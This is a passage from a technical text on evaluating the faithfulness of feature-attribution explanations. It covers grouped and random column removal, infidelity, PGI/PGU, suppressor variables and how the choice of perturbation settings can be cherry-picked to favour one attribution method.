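Testers can use correlation to look for such groups, since columns that carry similar information may be able to substitute for each other. Correlation is also another reason to change the columns together. If a table records height in both centimetres and inches, replacing only one of the values makes the row inconsistent.

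*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) defines the importance of a group G by exchanging its values between rows:

importance of G = E[L(f(X̃_G, X₋G), Y)] − E[L(f(X), Y)]

Here L measures the model's error, Y is the correct answer, X̃_G contains the group's values from another row, and X₋G contains the unchanged columns. Taking all the exchanged values from the same row preserves the relationships within the group. The height columns are still consistent with each other, although they may no longer fit the person's weight.

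This formula measures importance over a dataset, but a tester could use the same replacement to check an explanation of one prediction. Replacing a larger group of columns together would preserve more relationships between columns. If the group contained every column, the altered row would be realistic, because it would be someone else's row, but the test would not show which column mattered.

The group has to be tested as a unit, because the importances of its columns don't always add up to the importance of the group. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), a study of bicycle traffic, points out that when one column is shuffled, the model can still use all the others. In the example with the maximum, the falls from removing x₁ and x₂ separately add up to 0, while removing both together causes a fall of 1. Shapley values can be added here, and their sum for the pair is also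 1.

Grouping correlated columns can hide a wrong explanation when the model uses only one of them. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset in which features A and B determine the label, but the model relies on C and D, which are correlated with them. A correct explanation of this model names C and D, but if the tester groups A with C and B with D, an explanation that names A and B can get the same score. Removing one column at a time would expose the mistake, because removing A or B wouldn't change the output.

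Retraining makes it harder to choose how many columns to perturb together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some columns nearly duplicate others (collinearity). This conflict could arise if, for example, one trained model relies on the first of two near-identical columns and a retrained model relies on the second. A ranking faithful to each model would then change after retraining, while a score for the pair could stay the same.

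### Drawing columns at random

Some tests avoid both rankings and fixed groups by removing random sets of columns. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution map has this property if, for every set S of n features:

Σ scores in S = f(x) − f(x with S set to 0)

When n = 1, each score must equal the fall in output from removing that feature alone. When n is the total number of features, the property is the same as the earlier check that the scores add up to the full change in output. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they compared satisfies the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one score per feature isn't enough to describe how features interact.

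They therefore measure how closely the two sides of the equation correlate. For each input, they draw 100 random sets of each size, from one feature to about 80% of them. They tested images and text but no tables, although they say the procedure suits any kind of input. In all their experiments, the correlation for explanations made by removing one feature at a time fell as the sets grew.

Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, defined earlier, makes the same comparison for subsets of one chosen size and allows replacement values other than zero.

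Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error, which they call infidelity:

infidelity = E over I of [ ( Σ Iᵢ × φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i and I is the change made to the input. The first term is the fall the map predicts, and the second is the actual fall. Lower values are better. The change can remove a random subset, move the whole input to a baseline or add noise.

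Applying these measures to the model with the maximum shows how much depends on subset size:

| Columns removed together | Correlation, Shapley map | Correlation, single-column map | Infidelity, Shapley map | Infidelity, single-column map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 | 1 |

Going from one column to two reverses the result. The correlations are exactly 1 or −1 because each row of three subsets contains only two distinct falls, so a real table would give less extreme values. In the second row, the Shapley map has a perfect correlation even though it predicts a fall of 0.9 for x₁ and x₃ together when the real fall is 0.4. Correlation measures only whether predicted and actual falls vary together, while infidelity penalises the error in size.

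Yeh and colleagues explain that small subsets test the importance of individual features and large ones test their combined importance. They also prove that the distribution of subsets determines which explanation is optimal. If the tester removes features one at a time, the optimal explanation is the one made the same way. A particular mixture of subset sizes makes Shapley values optimal instead. In a 20-column table, this mixture includes subsets of 1 column and subsets of 19 columns each about five times as often as subsets of 10.

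### What changes as the subset grows

A random subset reveals redundancy only if it contains all the columns that can replace each other. Suppose two columns in a 20-column table are interchangeable. A random subset of 2 columns has about a 0.5% chance of containing both, so 100 such subsets will more likely than not miss the pair. The chance is 8% for subsets of 6, 24% for subsets of 10 and 63% for subsets of 16.

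Very large subsets have a different problem, because they all remove nearly the same columns. With 16 of 20 columns missing, any two subsets share at least 12, so the test mostly compares which four columns remain. With all 20 missing, there is only one subset, so no correlation can be computed. Tables with few columns also have few possible subsets. The Iris flower dataset has four measurements per flower, and Bhatt and colleagues used subsets of two, of which there are only six.

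Their results for MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, compare two subset sizes on a task of predicting sepsis. Higher correlations are better:

| Attribution method | Zero, 10 features | Zero, 20 features | Average, 10 features | Average, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
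| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| DeepLift | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

"Zero" and "average" are the replacement values. A different method ranks first in each of the four settings, and the plain gradient ranks last in one setting with 20 features and first in the other. Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness increases with subset size until the subset contains all the informative features. Here the correlation rose in five of the twelve comparisons, fell in six and stayed the same in one. This would fit their account only if 20 features was already past that point for some methods.

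Some of these differences may be noise. SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, yet their scores differ by 0.28 in the first column, and the table gives no margins of error. The subset sizes are also hard to interpret. Bhatt and colleagues say they extracted 17 features from MIMIC, which is too few for a subset of 20. The model may have had more inputs than that, so it isn't clear what share of the input either subset covered.

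Recent studies still tend to fix one subset size. *VARSHAP* (2025) drew 100 subsets of 6 features to compute the faithfulness correlation for every dataset. The share of a table that 6 features cover varies widely. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, the smallest dataset has only 4 features, too few to draw 6, while the largest has 1,776, of which 6 is 0.3%. The datasets average about 93 features, less than half the Quantus default subset size of 224, which suits images.

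*NObSP* (2026) uses the faithfulness correlation for tables but deletes whole regions when it tests coarse image maps, because those maps can't resolve single pixels. It warns that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods. For tables, a tester could similarly draw random groups of columns. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) adapts Sensitivity-n to image segments and reports a better signal-to-noise ratio on high-dimensional data. For German Credit, the equivalent would be to draw from the 20 original variables instead of the 60 encoded columns.

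### Small noise instead of removal

OpenXAI includes two scores that measure how much the output changes when the tester perturbs some of the columns. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) uses the k highest-scoring columns, and higher is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the other columns, and lower is better. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) describes the perturbation as adding noise for tables and removing words for text, and summarises the scores over several values of k by the area under a curve.

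PGI can be written as:

PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x′) |

Here x′ is a copy of the input with noise in the top k columns, so PGI depends on both k and the amount of noise. In a linear model whose columns all have weight w, independent noise with standard deviation σ gives a PGI of about 0.8 × w × σ × √k. In this model, PGI doubles if σ doubles or if k quadruples.

The amount of noise can also change which columns seem to matter. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.8 in the earlier model, the second column affects the output only when noise raises it above the first. When noise is added to x₂ alone with a standard deviation of 0.05, that almost never happens. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change in the output is about 0.12. Small noise therefore tests how the model behaves close to this row, but it takes larger noise to detect the backup column.

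When both columns are exactly 1, adding noise to single columns gives the opposite result to removing them. Upward noise in x₁ raises the maximum even though removing x₁ doesn't lower it. The average change is 0.40σ for x₁ and 0.32σ for x₃, so the Shapley map now scores better on a one-column PGI.

The same kind of reversal appears in two studies of HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit lines. Agarwal and colleagues explained a logistic regression model, and their results include:

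| Attribution map, HELOC | PGI, higher is better | PGU, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient times input | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 |

The plain gradient tied for first, while SHAP and gradient times input were barely better than random. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced columns with a baseline value and compared the two removal orders. In its test on a linear model, the gradient was only slightly better than random, and methods that measure contributions relative to a baseline did best.

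This fits the proof by Picard and colleagues that zero replacement favours methods that multiply the weight by the input, while additive noise favours the gradient alone. Results also depend on which version of a method is tested. Integrated Gradients tied with the plain gradient in OpenXAI, which for a linear model implies that OpenXAI left out the usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Iselborn and colleagues found that removing this multiplication lowered the score of Integrated Gradients in their removal test.

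They propose correcting the removal test for maps that describe local behaviour. At each step they multiply the change in output by the sign of the column's score and the sign of the change made to the column. A map that correctly indicates that raising a column raises the output then gets credit both when lowering the column reduces the output and when raising it increases the output. They recommend using this alongside the ordinary score. The corrected test accounts for direction but not for redundancy, because a column that changes nothing when removed alone still scores 0.

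### Columns that cancel noise

A column can matter to a model even if it contains no information about the answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with two columns:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

Here z is the correct answer, either −1 or 1, and η is noise. The second column, a suppressor variable, is useless alone, but the model x₁ − x₂ uses it to cancel the noise and recover z perfectly.

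Suppose z is 1 and η is 2. Then x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2, and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to 0 changes the output to 3, so x₂ counts as important in a test that measures the size of the change. Setting x₁ to 0 changes the output to −2.

Wilming and colleagues prove a more general version in which the noise in the two columns has correlation c. They remove a column by setting its weight to zero and measure the increase in squared error. For the suppressor this is:

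importance of x₂ = α² × c² × s₁²

Here s₁² is the variance of the noise in x₁, and α is a positive scaling factor that depends on c and the noise in both columns. The importance is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give about 1.02 for the informative column and 0.25 for the suppressor. Shuffling the suppressor between rows instead of removing it doubles its importance to 0.51.

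Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the explanation. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the correct answer, and x₂ has none. But faithfulness concerns what the model relied on, and this model relies on x₂, so a removal test should credit it. It would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ predicts the outcome, for example that a doctor should treat it as a symptom.

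Removing x₁ and x₂ together changes the output from z to 0, so the change equals the signal, without noise. The group test therefore measures their joint contribution but can't show that x₁ supplied the signal and x₂ the correction. OpenXAI's artificial data can't show how its scores handle such cases, because Agarwal and colleagues made the features independent within each cluster.

### Groups that match the stated reasons

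In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons. The procedure compares fixed-length lists of features by the features' mean contribution, using Shapley values calculated against a baseline.

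Suppose such a list has room for two reasons and the contributions to a refusal are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, as in the example with the maximum. The procedure would pick x₁ and x₂ and leave out x₃. If x₁ is late payments in the past year and x₂ is late payments in the past two years, the applicant gets nearly the same reason twice. Grouping the two columns as payment history would leave room for x₃.

Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between such tests needs a justification from the setting. The choice of column group needs one too. If the notice gives "payment history" as one reason, the tester should alter all the payment columns together, because altering only one tests a narrower claim than the one the applicant received.

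## When the choice of region size decides which method wins

A tester who doesn't have to justify the settings of a perturbation test can try several and report the ones that favour a preferred attribution method. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström did this to see how much ordinary-looking settings could change the result.

They list four settings that an evaluator has to fix:

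- the partition size, which is the number of pixels altered between readings
- the replacement method
- the aggregation, which turns the outputs into one score, either as the area under the curve or as a correlation with the attribution scores
- the normalisation, which rescales the maps so that different methods have comparable values.

Researchers must also choose the order in which to remove regions and when to stop. As the worked example mentions, very small partitions can have adversarial effects, and large ones give coarse curves. Small partitions can also require too many model runs. Some researchers use the image's width in pixels as a compromise.

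Partition size here is a step size more than a region size, because the pixels in a partition don't have to be neighbours.

### Picking settings to favour one method

The study compares the attribution methods LRP, Saliency (the size of the gradient at each pixel) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values). It uses a small network, LeNet, on three datasets of 28 by 28 pixel images: MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays). For ImageNet it uses a larger network, ResNet-18.

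The researchers allow three partition sizes (half, one and two times the image's width), three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and normalisation on or off, which makes 18 combinations. The starting settings are one image width, uniform noise and no normalisation. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better.

One form of manipulation searches for the setting a that gives a single method its best score. The other form also tries to make the competitors look worse:

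maximise F(eₘ, a) − Σ F(eⱼ, a), summed over the other methods j

Here F is the evaluation score, where higher is better, and eₘ is the favoured method's map. If lower scores are better, the search minimises this quantity instead.

Changing only what replaces the perturbed region can change which method wins. On MNIST with uniform noise, Saliency came first with 20.23 (lower is better), followed by KernelSHAP with 23.94 and LRP with 25.19. With blur, LRP came first with 19.31, followed by Saliency with 22.96 and KernelSHAP with 24.87.

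The winners across all the datasets were:

| Dataset | Starting settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring Saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

Manipulating the settings changed which method came first in three of the eight cases where the favoured method wasn't already winning. Two of those three were close. On PneumoniaMNIST, Saliency beat KernelSHAP by 0.38 under one choice of settings and lost by 0.40 under another, on scores of about 20. The study gives no margins of error for these scores, so chance could explain which of the two came first.

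### What partition size contributed

The study never varies partition size alone, and its results tables don't list the settings behind each manipulated score, though some scores suggest what the settings were. A digit image has 784 pixels, so steps of 28 pixels give 28 readings. If the area counts the gap between two readings as one unit, the highest possible score is 27. One manipulated result gives LRP a score of 51.41, which must come from steps of 14 pixels, since these give 56 readings and a maximum of 55.

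Dividing each MNIST score by its maximum gives the model's average output along the curve:

| Pixels per step | Result | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | Average outputs, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (inferred) | Favouring Saliency | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 | 0.93, 0.76, 0.90 |
| 28 | Starting settings | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 | 0.93, 0.75, 0.89 |
| 56 (inferred) | Favouring KernelSHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 | 0.93, 0.75, 0.89 |

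The averages are almost identical, so these three results probably differ only in step size. The scores change by a factor of more than four, but the order of the methods stays the same. The PneumoniaMNIST result favouring LRP fits the same pattern.

Larger steps should have this effect, since they only reduce the number of readings. Some of the reported gains are therefore only a change of scale. The search for LRP's best MNIST score lowered it from 25.20 to 7.86, and doubling the step accounts for about three quarters of that drop.

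Normalisation probably had little effect either, since rescaling a map leaves its pixels in the same order. Most of the real change must then have come from the replacement. The study doesn't test solid regions, whose size can affect the ranking. For example, GradCAM came first on time series when the regions were large.

### Averaging ranks as a defence

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a defence called Mean Resilience Rank, which works as follows:

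1. List the acceptable settings.
2. Score every attribution method under each of them.
3. Rank the methods within each setting, giving 0 to the lowest score, 1 to the next and so on.
4. Divide the ranks by the number of methods and average them over all the settings.

With three methods, the possible values in a single setting are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Averaged over all datasets, LRP came first with 0.29, followed by KernelSHAP (0.31) and Saliency (0.41).

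These ranks are hard to reconcile with the scores. On FashionMNIST, LRP has an average rank of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.00, which would mean it came second under every setting. Yet in the result favouring Saliency, LRP came last, scoring 43.80 against 37.36 and 31.83 for the other two methods. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method is best, whatever the merits of the procedure.

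The defence stops a tester from reporting one favourable setting out of an agreed list, but not from choosing a favourable list. Suppose method A wins with regions of 1% and 2% of the input, and method B wins with 5% and 10%. Two lists that both look reasonable then give different winners, since A comes first on a list of 1%, 2% and 5%, and B comes first on a list of 2%, 5% and 10%.

Near-duplicate settings can also bias the average. If step size and normalisation hardly affect the ranking of methods, the study's 18 combinations amount to little more than three replacements, two of which are noise. Results with noise then make up about two thirds of the average, which favours methods that do well with noise.

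A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B in two settings out of three, so A has the better average rank. The tester then adds C and D, which always score worse than B but beat A in the third setting. Although the maps from A and B haven't changed, A's ranks are now 0, 0 and 3 (counting from 0) and B's are 1, 1 and 0, which gives B the better average.

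The researchers acknowledge that the ranks depend on which methods are compared and that a badly chosen list of settings could make manipulation easier. They suggest a shared public database of benchmark results. A published list of settings, fixed before anyone sees the scores, would address the choice of range more directly.

### Are the scores reliable in the first place?

Even an honest tester may get a ranking that doesn't hold for the next image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector on each image, then calculated how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

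α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, in MoRF order with mean replacement after 100 pixels were removed, about 10% of the image. It was 0.29 after 20 pixels. Without the edge detector, which MoRF consistently ranked low, the value after 100 pixels was 0.37.

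The two removal orders also favoured different methods. SHAP and gradient times input did best in MoRF order, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in LeRF order. The edge detector doesn't use the model, but it gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little information.

Tomsett and colleagues removed only single pixels. They decided against square regions because choosing a size requires assumptions about the scale of the features in the images. They also point out that one pixel covers about the same share of a CIFAR-10 image as a 9 by 9 patch does of an ImageNet image. However, a single pixel is much less likely to contain a whole feature. Their experiment used one model, and they present it as proof that these scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

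Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets. Most types of metric correlated only weakly with one another, and no set of metrics was the most consistent everywhere. Versions of the same metric that used different replacements agreed much better, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.87 for pixel deletion on ImageNet.

This result is compatible with the manipulation study because the two measure different things. A high correlation here means that a method tends to score well on the same images with one replacement as with another. If blur improved LRP's score by the same amount on every image, the correlation would be perfect even if the improvement moved LRP ahead of the other methods.

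Gevaert and colleagues also compared single-pixel deletion with IROF, using about 100 segments per image. The two agreed more closely on small images, where a segment has about 8 pixels, than on large ones, where it has about 500. Region size may explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The pixel version stopped after deleting 15% of the image, while IROF continued until every segment was removed, and the datasets differed in more than image size.

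A different approach is to add noise to the input or the model's weights and check how the test's results change. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues do this with MetaQuantus, the framework in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, a good test should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus measures how well the test meets each of these four requirements and averages the results into a single number between 0 and 1.

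On ImageNet, pixel-flipping averaged 0.70 and the faithfulness correlation averaged 0.48. The faithfulness correlation's weakness was ranking under weak noise, where only 0.33 to 0.34 of the ranks stayed the same, about the 0.33 that random ranking would give with three attribution methods. Pixel-flipping kept 0.71 to 0.72 of the ranks the same.

The researchers also built a deliberately useless test that returns the same scores whatever the explanation. It met both requirements for weak noise and neither for strong noise, so its combined result was 0.5, slightly higher than the faithfulness correlation's. Hedström and colleagues stress that even a high combined result can't prove that a test measures faithfulness.

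They kept the step size for pixel-flipping fixed. For the faithfulness correlation, they tried subsets of 28, 52, 102 and 128 pixels with three replacements and found little difference. The largest subset covers about 0.26% of a 224×224-pixel image, so the result doesn't extend to large subsets. It also doesn't concern solid regions.

### Three policies for choosing the size

The simplest policy is to fix the size in advance. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, uses chunks of 1% for the perturbation metrics that support chunking. Fixing the size takes little work and prevents the tester from choosing it to suit the results, provided they haven't already seen how the methods perform. But the fixed size may be a bad one. In the worked example, regions of six positions gave a correct map a gap of 0, and fixing that size in advance would not have changed the result.

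A fixed size can also unintentionally favour some methods. *DocXEval* uses the same segments and replacement values for testing as for computing the attributions, which can help methods that build their maps by removing segments.

The second policy is to report results for several sizes. If one method wins at every size, the choice of size can't explain its lead within that range. Hesse and colleagues' check with 16 and 64 patches is a small example. If the winner changes, readers can see where, but they can't tell from the results which size to believe.

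Sweeping over region sizes adds relatively few runs, because larger patches need fewer. For a 224-pixel image, patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide take 784, 196 and 49 runs per removal order. The total of 1,029 is 31% more than the smallest patches need alone. Sweeping over replacements takes more computation, because each replacement needs a full set of runs. The tester still chooses the range of sizes, so a sweep is most convincing when that range is based on something other than the results, such as the smallest and largest objects in the images.

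The third policy is to choose the size that gives the largest order gap on separate data. A tester would set aside some images, calculate the average gap for each candidate size, and use only the size with the largest average on the test images. As with high CMI values on time series, the reasoning is that a larger gap means a wider margin over a random map. Using separate images prevents the tester from choosing a size that happens to suit the test images.

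They don't prevent the choice from favouring one kind of map. Suppose a fine-grained map and a coarse map have these gaps:

| Map | Small regions | Large regions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Coarse | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The policy picks large regions, so the coarse map wins. If the tester adds a second fine-grained map with the same gaps as the first, the averages become 0.43 and 0.40, so the policy picks small regions and the fine-grained maps win. Using more images wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from the mix of maps.

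Gevaert and colleagues' results make this a realistic worry. On the larger images, GradCAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, did well on some metrics, while three methods with fine-grained maps did well on others. The researchers suggest the difference in grain could be the cause. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) makes the related argument that metrics such as PGI may simply be biased toward particular methods. For any such metric, someone could define a new attribution method that produces whichever map scores best.

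The best solution is to choose the region size without using the competing methods. The tester could take a few reference maps, damage copies by known amounts, and pick the size at which the test most often scores the original above the damaged copy. The size would then depend on how well the test detects errors, and adding another method to the comparison couldn't change it.

The tester has to decide which errors matter before choosing the region size, because the size affects which errors the test can reveal. If the tester shifts a map by 4 pixels, patches 8 pixels wide may reveal the error, but patches 32 pixels wide will mostly keep the same ranking. If the tester swaps two quarters of the map, both sizes can reveal the swap. The small shift doesn't matter when checking whether a model looked at the correct lung, but it does when checking the outline of a tumour.
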